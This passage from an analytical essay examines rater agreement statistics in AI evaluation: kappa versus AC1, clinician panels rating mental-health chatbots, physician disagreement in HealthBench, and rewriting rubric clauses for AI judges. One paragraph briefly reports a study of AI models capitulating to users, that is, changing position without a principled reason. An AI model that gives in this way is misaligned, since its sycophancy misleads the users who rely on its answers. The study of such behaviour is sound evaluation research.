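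Because of this assumption, AC1 stays high when raters agree on a rare condition, while kappa can be very low. In an example from *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, the same ratings for schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappa values with AC1 values or describing them with the same words.

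In the stigma study, how strong the agreement looks depends on the measure. The table below gives the paper's percentages and AC1 values, along with kappas calculated from those percentages.

| Pair in round 3 | Same label | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two returning annotators | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Newcomer and one returning annotator | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Newcomer and the other | 55.3% | 0.11 | 0.24 |

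The newcomer marked 67 percent of texts as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30 and 25 percent. AC1 penalises this difference and showed very little agreement between the newcomer and the others. Kappa hardly penalises it, because the agreement expected by chance is calculated from each person's own rate and is low when the rates differ this much. By kappa, the newcomer agreed with the returning annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, although that agreement was fairly low.

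The counts behind these percentages show that the newcomer had a much lower threshold for stigma than the returning annotators, rather than an unrelated idea of it. The newcomer marked 100 of the 150 texts as stigmatising, and the returning annotators marked 45 and 37. The newcomer's 100 included 38 of the 45 and 35 of the 37, so the newcomer recognised nearly everything that either colleague called stigma, but also marked many texts that neither of them had. The returning annotators both marked only 18 of the same texts, and most of their agreement came from texts that neither had marked.

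### Why agreement fell

The returning annotators' agreement hardly changed, from 68.3 percent in round 2 to 69.3 percent in round 3, and their AC1 fell only from 0.52 to 0.49. This is evidence against harder texts as an alternative explanation. The team deliberately looked for more difficult cases as the project went on, but harder texts should have divided the returning annotators too. Difficulty could still have played a part if a better rule offset its effect on those annotators.

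In round 3, the team added a rule telling annotators to separate texts that display stigma from texts that only discuss or criticise it. The returning annotators could interpret this rule using earlier arguments over particular texts, but the newcomer could not. The final labels, which the team settled by discussion, show how hard this distinction is to make. A Reddit post describing how people with borderline personality disorder lash out at those closest to them counted as free of stigma, while a post by someone whose mother called their ADHD "an excuse" counted as stigmatising.

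The paper also gives two versions of the rule that are hard to reconcile. In the prompts for language models, a text that only describes someone else's stigmatising act counts as stigma. In the account of the annotators' procedure, it counts only if the passage itself displays stigmatising language, treatment or attribution. A newcomer who followed the broader version would mark more texts as stigma than colleagues who used the narrower one. Baes and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

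The newcomer may also have been an unusually strict judge of other people's language. With only one newcomer, the study can't separate the effect of missing the earlier discussions from the effect of temperament. If several newcomers had all marked about two-thirds of the texts, that would suggest the document was the cause. If their rates had varied widely, the document would still be flawed because it left the threshold open, but there would be no basis for saying that the group had an unwritten standard.

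This failure would do less harm to simple preference labels. A rater who must choose between two responses in random order can't make the equivalent mistake of marking too many texts as stigmatising, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. Raters need thresholds again when a project asks how much better one response is or allows ties. Ties accounted for most of the disagreements in the Baichuan study.

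### When a refined rubric carries over

A complete test of a rubric measures how well fresh raters agree with one another and with the panel that wrote it. If they agree with one another but not with the panel, the wording is clear but does not express what the panel meant. If they agree with neither, the wording is too open to interpretation. The hate-speech experiment and the peer-review study report only agreement among fresh raters, and the stigma study reports only a newcomer's agreement with established annotators. A rubric could therefore have passed one study's test and failed another's.

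The studies give some reason to think that the wording of guidelines matters more than a common background among the people who apply them. The crowd workers who judged hate speech shared little besides the guidelines, and they agreed very well. The newcomer to the stigma study worked in the same field as the rest of the team but still judged borderline cases differently. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare scores directly, and the peer-review students' shared training may well have helped them. But developers shouldn't assume that hiring people with the panel's qualifications will make up for gaps in its rubric.

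The revisions that helped outsiders also tended to give them something they could apply without knowing what the guideline writers had in mind. The clearest case in the peer-review study was the addition of worked examples. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), three annotators from outside the research team judged how AI models responded to disagreement, including whether a model that changed its position had a principled reason or had merely given in. In a pilot with 30 conversations, agreement on that question fell short of the researchers' minimum of 0.7.

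They then required annotators to quote the words that showed a principled reason, choose "capitulation" whenever the reason was ambiguous, and use a new category for borderline cases that leaned towards capitulation. Afterwards, kappa on this question was 0.74 for one AI model's conversations and 0.72 for another's. The annotators had received training during the pilot, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement.

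A default for ambiguous cases is the easiest of these rules to pass on, and also the riskiest. It leads two annotators who have no idea why a model changed its answer to give the same label, whether or not that label is right. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* acknowledges that its stricter rubric makes "principled" labels rarer by construction. Similarly, if a panel told preference raters to choose the shorter response whenever they were unsure, new raters would agree more often, but the reward model would learn to favour short answers.

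## Two clinician panels rating mental-health chatbots

A clearer rubric can settle what a word means, but raters may still disagree about what a good answer should do. Mental-health support is a hard test for any rubric because no laboratory test or verified fact can settle which rater is right. In two 2026 studies, small panels of clinicians rated how chatbots respond to people in distress. The clinicians on one panel barely agreed with each other, while those on the other agreed well.

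Both panels scored responses one at a time and produced no preference labels. Still, the contrast between them is relevant to whether a panel can write a rubric that experts with different outlooks will apply in the same way.

### Three psychiatrists at Stanford

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) chose three certified psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treat. The team wrote 90 messages from invented users with problems ranging from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to psychosis, and had four AI models answer each one, for a total of 360 responses.

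The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table gives the agreement on each factor and the average score from each psychiatrist (A, B and C in the paper).

| Factor | ICC, single rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
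|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
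| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These figures are very low for specialists who had practised together. Part of the reason may be that the responses were too alike. Most of the averages are close to 4, and if four capable models all give fairly good answers, even modest differences between raters will be larger than the differences between answers and lower the ICC.

Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have examined in person. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

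### A score of 4 and a score of 2

The boundaries factor covers whether a chatbot makes its limits clear and recommends professional help when a user needs it. C's scores on this factor hardly varied, with 332 of the 360 responses getting a 2. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4 (96 percent) and to 169 of the other 190 (89 percent), so the gap between A's 4s and C's 2s is little evidence of direct opposition.

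Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low, but a constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. Suppose one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. They differ on every response, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only half the time. Alpha is then 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, although neither rater has ranked any response above another.

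The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive (95 percent confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123), so the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together, but only slightly. They differed most obviously in how high they scored responses in general.

The wording of the scale helps explain the gap between A and C. The description for a 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. Many responses could fall between these. For example, a response that suggests seeing a doctor and diagnoses nothing, but never mentions that the chatbot is an AI, meets half of each description.

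Interviews after the rating revealed that A and C had filled this gap differently. C gave high scores only to responses that reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Averaging the two psychiatrists' scores of 4 and 2 gives 3, which on this scale describes a response with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Since neither psychiatrist held that view, the example supports the researchers' objection to averaging experts' ratings, at least where each point on the scale describes something different.

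### Three clinical frameworks

Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally gave a good score to one that avoided active harm, even if it offered little help. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe response could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again. C stressed culture and stage of development, and said that a response suited to one cultural community might be completely wrong for another.

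Jafari and colleagues call these outlooks "frameworks", meaning the mental models and methods that guide a clinician's work. Formal guidelines, professional experience, life experience and culture all shape them. The researchers conclude that the three psychiatrists understood the task and disagreed on principle.

The evidence for boundaries is good, because C described a strict standard that matches C's scores. The harm factors fit the account less well. On both harm scales, 5 means no harm, so C, who gave the highest scores, saw the least potential for harm. B saw the most, and the "safety-first" A was in between. C was strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm, which is harder to explain by a single demanding outlook. The researchers, however, took C's high harm scores to mean that C saw the most potential for harm.

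The interviews also came after the ratings, and the team analysed them to explain the statistical patterns. People's explanations of their scores can be more coherent than the reasoning that produced them. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't separate the effect of a psychiatrist's framework from that psychiatrist's inconsistency. Chance alone doesn't explain the consistent gaps between the raters' averages, but the gaps could come from either a clinical philosophy or a habit of scoring high or low.

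The three psychiatrists differed most on responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm. On average, their scores were about 0.60 points from their shared mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. The 0.14-point gap is small on a five-point scale but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022). Jafari and colleagues suggest that clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be with someone in danger.

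The disagreement extends beyond these three people. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, and their answers on safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly. A conference audience has little chance to practise with a rubric, though, so the poll is better evidence of how much psychiatrists disagree before training than of how much they might disagree after it.

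### Six clinicians at Spring Health

The other study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, tested VERA-MH, an automated chatbot safety test from the mental-health company Spring Health. One AI model plays a user who may be at risk of suicide, the chatbot under test replies, and a second AI model judges the whole conversation using a written rubric. To find out whether the AI judge could stand in for clinicians, the study had six Spring Health clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations. One psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had taken part.

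An earlier preprint of the study, *VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), describes how the clinicians prepared. They practised on 40 other conversations over three rounds, and an expert gave them feedback in small groups and individually. Six counsellors and therapists began the training, but only the four whose ratings most closely matched a psychologist's reference ratings went on to the main study. OpenAI selected its labellers in a similar way in 2020, and in both cases the selection favours the kind of agreement that the researchers then measured.

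The clinicians answered 30 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about specific faults rather than choosing an overall score. One fault was failing to give a crisis line or similar resource when the user needed one. The form covered five dimensions and began each with the most serious faults. A yes to any of these produced the rating "high potential for harm" and moved the clinician on to the next dimension. If there were no serious faults, a lesser one produced "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A conversation with no faults on a dimension was rated "best practice", and a fourth category, "not relevant", covered conversations with no sign of risk.

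Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their majority rating and the main AI judge, GPT-4o. For three other models used as judges, alpha with the majority rating ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, and pairs of clinicians agreed 83 percent of the time. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 27.5 percent of mismatches. Such extreme splits can easily occur because the form lets a single "yes" to a question about a serious fault separate the two ratings. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the validity of the ratings.

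### Agreement on each dimension

The overall alpha of 0.77 is higher than the clinicians' alpha on any of the five dimensions, which the preprint reports separately.

| Dimension | Clinicians with one another | AI judge with the clinicians' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Confirms the risk by asking | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Guides the user to human care | 0.63 | 0.69 |
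| Holds a supportive conversation | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Follows AI boundaries | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Combining dimensions can raise alpha if chatbots do well on some and badly on others. Suppose two raters each mark 90 percent of conversations "good" on one dimension and 10 percent on another, picking the conversations at random. They match 82 percent of the time on each dimension, which is the rate expected by chance, so alpha is 0 on both. When the two dimensions are combined, half of all ratings are "good" and the agreement expected by chance falls to 50 percent. Alpha then rises to 0.64, even though the raters agree only that chatbots do better on the first dimension.

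The figures for single dimensions are therefore fairer to compare with Stanford's. The Spring Health clinicians' alphas range from 0.45 to 0.74, while the Stanford psychiatrists' alphas for their eight factors range from −0.203 to 0.209. The gap is still large and is widest for boundaries, where the clinicians agreed most and the psychiatrists agreed least.

Boundaries is also the only dimension on which the AI judge agreed with the majority less than the clinicians agreed with one another. The judge had the same questions and instructions as the clinicians but none of their training meetings. The clinicians may have shared an understanding of boundaries that the form did not convey, or GPT-4o may have applied the questions badly. On the other four dimensions, the judge had an advantage because it was compared with the majority rating, which cancels out some individual errors.

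### The rule that fills in later ratings

When a clinician found no sign of suicide risk in a conversation and the chatbot had raised no false alarm, the survey software marked all five dimensions "not relevant". Three clinicians who agreed on that one point therefore automatically agreed on five ratings. The rule could also turn one disagreement into five if one clinician saw no risk and the other two did. About 12 percent of the clinicians' ratings were "not relevant".

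In one check, Bentley and colleagues removed the ratings on the last four dimensions for every conversation in which at least one rater had triggered the rule. In another, they left out any case with a "not relevant" rating and counted a difference between neighbouring categories as less serious than one between extremes. The clinicians' alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.81 across these checks, so the automatic ratings do not explain their high agreement.

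For the AI judge and the clinicians, the checks gave values between 0.71 and 0.79, somewhat below the original 0.81. The automatic rule may therefore have contributed a little to the judge's result. Both checks still combined the five dimensions, so they don't remove the effect of combining them.

### An earlier trial of the same test

Spring Health's first attempt was much more like the Stanford study. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 licensed clinicians rated 75 conversations with an earlier rubric after limited training. Two clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57 percent of the time.

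The clinicians agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance. They chose "best practice" for 46 percent of ratings and "actively damaging" for 7 percent, and nearly all the rest fell into a combined middle category. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would match between 40 and 44 percent of the time, and the clinicians matched 43 percent of the time. The researchers attributed the low agreement to limited training and to response options that were hard to tell apart.

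By the 2026 study, two clinicians differed only 17 percent of the time. This is good evidence that poor agreement about chatbot safety can improve, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. The company had rewritten the rubric, added training and dropped the trainees who matched the reference least, and the raters and conversations were also different.

In a later account of the test, also titled *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) credit the chain of yes-or-no questions with making clinicians more consistent. That is plausible, but the validation study they cite had no group that used the same criteria without the chain, so it can't show how much the format contributed.

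### What differed between the two panels

| | Stanford | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation of the raters | Three psychiatrists chosen for their differences | Psychologists, counsellors and therapists, with trainees kept for matching a reference |
| Employer | No common employer reported | Spring Health, which developed the test |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Three practice rounds on 40 conversations |
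| Feedback during the rating | None reported | After each batch of 30 conversations |
| Scale | Five ordered levels | Four categories |
| Criteria | General descriptions of quality | Questions about specific faults |
| Automatic ratings | None | "Not relevant" on one dimension carries over to the rest |
| Material | Single responses on many conditions | Whole conversations about suicide risk |

The robustness checks largely rule out the automatic ratings as an explanation for the clinicians' agreement. Feedback between batches can't have produced the initial agreement, because alpha was already 0.81 on the first batch, before the clinicians had received any feedback. Alpha was 0.78 for the first two batches together and 0.77 for all three. The feedback may still have kept the clinicians' ratings from diverging in later batches.

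The effect of the number of categories on agreement is harder to judge. People match exactly more often when they have fewer options, but the Stanford measures give partial credit for near misses, so having five levels did not necessarily put the psychiatrists at a disadvantage. The spread of quality may have mattered more. Spring Health's clinicians used "best practice" for 31 percent of ratings, "suboptimal" for 34 percent and "high potential for harm" for 24 percent, so the conversations had clear differences in quality that the clinicians could agree on.

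The remaining explanations are the choice of raters, their common employer, the training and the concrete criteria. All of these favoured agreement in the same study, so the agreement can't be credited to the training or the form alone. Bentley and colleagues warn that shared procedures, workplace culture and risk guidelines may have inflated their result. They also say that nobody knows whether it would hold without intensive training. All of them worked for Spring Health and owned equity in it, which gave them a stake in the result, but they have published the ratings and code so others can check the calculations.

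### Whether experts can settle such disagreements

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration or discussion could have resolved the disagreement at Stanford. They argue that the psychiatrists had already calibrated, and that a longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. They also think that someone would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy to settle the disputes, and that discussion can't reveal a correct answer if there isn't one. In Stanford HAI's article, Jafari adds that averaging experts' scores will not reach the truth if the experts disagree, whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000 of them.

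The warning about conformity agrees with what Dalkey and Sackman found in Delphi panels. But the researchers also write that longer or iterative calibration "might have improved surface-level consistency", and they acknowledge in their limitations that better calibration might address some of the differences in framework. We can't tell from one 90-minute session what three rounds of practice would have done. The first VERA-MH trial also had near-chance agreement, and agreement was far better after its researchers changed the rubric, the training and the raters.

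Raters can produce consistent training data if they apply the same rule, even if they disagree about good care. The VERA-MH rubric has a rule on the point that divided psychiatrists A and C. If a chatbot fails to remind the user that it is an AI, the conversation is "suboptimal but low potential for harm" on boundaries, unless it also has a more serious fault. A could think the reminder unnecessary but still notice that it was missing, so both psychiatrists could give the same rating.

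Such a rule favours one side of the dispute without showing that side is right. Spring Health drew its criteria from research, clinical guidelines and outside comments, and on this point its rule was closer to C. A rule that accepted any response recommending professional help would have favoured A, and clinicians might have applied it just as consistently. Jafari and colleagues are therefore right that agreement would not show whose standard is better. Their claim that experts with different standards can't label consistently has less support.

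Some of the psychiatrists' concerns would be harder to turn into rules. B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving a response, and that another rater might imagine a different person. C made a similar point about the user's isolation, culture and access to help. More detail about the user in the prompt might reduce such disagreement, though a general-purpose chatbot often has to answer without it.

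Having raters compare two responses would remove the disagreement at Stanford that came from some scoring more strictly than others, but their frameworks would still matter. Suppose a user writes that he is drinking more and that hangovers are affecting his work. One response says it comes from an AI, not a professional, and tells him in two flat sentences to see a doctor. The other is warm, suggests ways to cut down and mentions a doctor, but has no disclaimer. C might choose the first for its clear boundaries, and B might choose the second because the user is more likely to act on it. A rubric clause such as "prefer the safer response" would not help, since each could reasonably call their own choice safer.

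As an alternative to consensus, Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their framework before rating, and that developers keep each framework's ratings separate to preserve information that averaging would lose. But the Stanford panel had only one person for each framework, so its results can't show whether another safety-first psychiatrist would have agreed with A. If two people with the same declared framework disagreed as much as A and C did, the labels would reflect individual habits more than shared frameworks.

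Neither study used a Delphi process. The Stanford psychiatrists discussed practice ratings openly in one session and then worked alone. The Spring Health trainees learned to match a psychologist's reference ratings, whereas a Delphi panel would have received anonymous summaries of its own judgements. Neither team gave its rubric to new raters.

A Delphi panel that had to give reasons for each rating would probably have exposed the dispute over AI reminders in its first round, and could then have written a rule about reminders before the main work began. At Stanford, the dispute emerged only in the interviews, after the psychiatrists had rated all 360 responses. The Delphi panel would still have had to choose between A's standard and C's, and a majority vote would have shown only which one had more supporters.

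## How much disagreement a better-worded rubric can remove

Rewording a rubric can remove only the disagreement that its wording causes. Raters also disagree because a prompt leaves something out, because they want different things from a response, and because each rater is somewhat inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to separate such causes in a large set of expert judgements.

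### Physicians grading medical conversations

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how AI models handle conversations about health. For part of it, physicians judged whether a model's response met a written criterion. The data contain 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each of which is one response judged on one of 34 criteria. Physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. About 94 percent of cases had only two graders, so most splits were one against one.

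The researchers first asked what makes verdicts vary. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted this model:

verdict = average + criterion effect + physician effect + remainder

A criterion's effect is positive if responses meet it more often than average, and a physician's effect is positive if that physician is more lenient than average. The model divides the total variance of the verdicts among the three terms.

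| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians' small share means few of them were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. When the researchers removed the verdicts of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But two physicians with different clinical frameworks can pass responses at the same rate and still disagree about which ones to pass, and the physician effect would not measure that disagreement.

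The model has no term for the individual case, so the remaining 81.8 percent includes differences between cases that physicians agree on, as well as disagreement that depends on the case. If both physicians pass one response and fail another on the same criterion, the verdicts vary even though the physicians agree.

We can roughly correct for this using the published figures. Two verdicts on the same case differ about 22 percent of the time. When verdicts are scored 0 or 1, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11. Subtracting the physician effect leaves about 0.106 for disagreement over particular cases. The other 0.042 of the remainder, more than a quarter of it, comes from differences between responses that the physicians agreed on.

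### What a small share of variance means

A second analysis measured disagreement directly, scoring each case 1 if its physicians split and 0 if they did not. The criterion explained 3.9 percent of the variance in these scores. The figure was 3.6 percent with two measures that account for how evenly the physicians split, and 6.9 percent with a model on a different statistical scale. Borgohain and Mariathas concluded that better rubrics alone would not raise the ceiling on agreement.

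Their figures do not support so strong a conclusion, because a share of variance is not the share of disagreement that rewriting could remove. Suppose physicians split on 15 percent of cases under half the criteria and on 31 percent under the other half, for an average of 23 percent. The criterion then explains

0.08² / (0.23 × 0.77) = 3.6 percent

of the variance, which matches the lowest HealthBench figure. Yet if a panel could make the worse half work as well as the better half, the rate of splits would fall from 23 to 15 percent, a reduction of about a third. The share of variance is small because nobody can predict well whether two physicians will split on one particular case, even when some criteria clearly cause more splits than others.

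A reduction of a third would be optimistic, since physicians may disagree on some criteria because the subject is hard. For example, they split on 30.0 percent of cases about seeking more context from the user and on 19.2 percent of cases about expressing uncertainty. But comparing criteria can't detect a fault that all of them share. If all 34 were equally vague, differences between them would explain none of the variance, but rewriting them might still reduce disagreement a great deal. To find out, someone would have to rewrite the criteria and ask physicians to grade with them again.

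One result does suggest that physicians interpret the criteria differently. When the researchers added a term for how each physician applies each criterion, the criterion's share of the variance in verdicts, 15.8 percent, split in half. If the new term accounts for about 8 percent of the variance, it also accounts for roughly an eighth of the disagreement within cases. A panel could find such consistent differences by comparing its members' verdicts on each criterion, then write a rule to settle them.

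The type of wording predicted little of the disagreement. Criteria that asked for more value judgements led to more splits, but the model that included this measure explained only 1.2 percent of the variation. *Autorubric* (2026), which covers rubrics for AI judges, reports disagreement on 27.9 percent of judgements that called for critical analysis and 14.3 percent of those about depth. Disagreement was highest for criteria with numerical thresholds, which one might expect to be the clearest, but there were only 30 such judgements. The paper warns that these results do not show that rewriting the criteria would make judgements more reliable.

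Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict splits from simple features such as response length and the wording of the criterion. Their best model of this kind scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An organiser therefore can't easily identify the disputed cases without having a panel label them.

### Missing information

Gaps in the prompt had a much clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The user could have resolved some of it by adding context or using less ambiguous words. The rest was medical uncertainty that no further detail from the user would remove.

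| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing raised the odds that physicians disagreed (the chance that they disagree divided by the chance that they agree) from 0.15 to 0.39, an odds ratio of 2.55. For medical uncertainty alone, the odds ratio was 1.01 (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Physicians can apparently agree on how a response should handle a question that medicine hasn't settled, perhaps by saying that it is unsettled.

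These categories explained about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, but again a developer might gain more than that figure suggests. If physicians had split as rarely on the unclear prompts as on the clear ones, there would have been about 31 percent fewer splits. This estimate assumes that the gaps caused the extra splits. But the analysis does not appear to adjust for which criteria the physicians applied, and unclear prompts may more often come with difficult criteria, such as whether the response asked the right follow-up questions.

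When a user leaves out information, a rubric can specify what raters should assume or how a good response deals with the gap, though it can't supply the information itself. For example, if a user asks what dose of a painkiller to take without mentioning other medicines, a clause could instruct raters to prefer the response that asks about them first. Two raters could both follow that clause even if they imagined different patients.

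A developer can also add the missing details to the prompt. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations* with questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" They had language models write follow-up questions and answers that supplied details, such as the user having high blood pressure, and showed these to raters comparing two responses. Three human raters judged each comparison, and the researchers measured how often a rater's verdict matched the majority.

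The details raised this rate among people by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on which AI models had written the responses. None of these three increases, each based on 100 comparisons, was statistically significant. Among AI judges, the rate rose by 7.8 to 10.6 points, and all three increases were significant. The people who saw the details also had to check both responses against each one before choosing, which may explain part of their gain.

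Without details about the user, people's verdicts matched the majority 66 to 71 percent of the time. That is low, since a two-to-one split among three raters already gives 67 percent. Missing information therefore seems to explain some of their disagreement but leave much of it unexplained. Labels made with the details apply only to the user described, so a reward model trained on them would need the same details as input.

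### Raters who change their minds

No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from lapses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. They suggest such inconsistency could account for 20 to 40 percent of the remainder in their model.

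*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured both kinds of disagreement in a task on recognising social influence techniques. Annotators labelled the same material before and after the main part of the project. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was 0.319 before and 0.327 after, while the average alpha between an annotator's own two sets of labels was 0.442. On this measure, annotators disagreed with themselves about four-fifths as much as with each other.

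Some of those changes may have been improvements, because the annotators gained experience between rounds. Experts were more consistent than non-experts, with an alpha of 0.514 against their own earlier labels. Agreement among experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405. Among non-experts it barely changed, from 0.290 to 0.286, so practice alone did little to bring their labels closer together.

Developers can avoid some of this noise by discarding weak preferences. After finding that people often changed their minds about "slightly better" choices, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only "much better" ones to test its model. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the close calls, where a rubric is most needed.

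### Rewriting the contested clauses

The proposal's central step is to rewrite the clauses that raters dispute. Han and Kim tried this with five AI judges: three Claude models and one small model each from OpenAI and Google. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in a dated record before the evaluation, but kept the record themselves instead of filing it with an outside registry.

The judges were AIs, not a human panel. They scored every item alone and did not deliberate. Only the editor, Claude Opus 5.5, read their reasons.

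1. The editor divided the rubrics for news summaries and everyday dialogue into separate clauses. The medical conversations came from HealthBench, whose 34 criteria served as clauses without changes. This made 75 clauses in total.
2. On a fifth of the material, every judge marked each clause as passed, failed or not applicable and gave a short reason.
3. The researchers counted how often pairs of judges gave opposite verdicts on each clause. For each quality that the judges rated, such as coherence, they selected the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half.
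4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. If all five judges had passed some items and failed others on that clause, the researchers attached up to two pairs of these as examples.
5. The judges scored the rest of the material with the original and the edited rubrics.

Higher agreement alone would not show that the disputes had identified the right clauses, because many kinds of editing can raise it. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scores for school essays with human scores. The researchers gave GPT-4o three example essays and more context, and had it score each quality separately. On word choice in one set of essays, its rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.439 to 0.554. The human raters had all used the original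 rubric, so this result concerns AI raters only.

Han and Kim used 23 random clauses as a control, which accounts for such effects. If anything, the control clauses had an advantage, because 16 of them came with examples, compared with 12 of the 23 contested clauses.

The table gives the effect of rewriting the contested clauses, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | News summaries | Medical conversations | Everyday dialogue |
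|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, compared with the original rubric | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Alpha, compared with rewriting random clauses | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

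The researchers had decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Of the three datasets, only the news summaries met that standard, and they did so in both comparisons. The apparent drop in agreement with physicians on the medical conversations was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons.

The summaries are good evidence that an editor can use disagreement to find where to work. We can conclude much less from the medical result, because the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15 percent of the cases in the evaluation. Agreement on those cases would have had to rise by about 0.33 to raise the overall alpha by 0.05. The five criteria also had no examples attached.

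One HealthBench criterion has the sort of fault that better wording might fix. A response meets it only if the response does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two judges passed a response that contained only questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response failed, then recorded the criterion as met. Apparently, the negative wording led it to record the wrong answer even though it had understood the response.

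### More agreement, but not with people

Han and Kim compared the judges' average scores on the news summaries with those of three human experts, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau was about 0.50 with the original rubric. The upper end of the interval for the change in tau was only 0.021, so a worthwhile improvement is unlikely.

The likely reason is that the editor could see that judges interpreted a clause in two ways but didn't know which interpretation the experts held. Suppose half the judges think a "relevant" summary must include every main point, as the experts do, and the other half think it must leave out minor ones. A judge picked at random has a 50 percent chance of agreeing with the experts. If the editor guesses which interpretation is right, all the judges will agree with each other afterwards, but the chance that they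 agree with the experts is still 50 percent.

On all three datasets, rewriting random clauses left the judges slightly closer to people than rewriting contested clauses did. The largest gap was 0.022, on the summaries. The intervals for all three gaps include zero, so this is only weak evidence that the extra consensus did harm.

Other work confirms that AI judges can share a standard that people don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 AI judges with human raters on tests in eight languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 to 66 percent as high as agreement among people. Most of that gap disappeared on the one rubric with verifiable answers.

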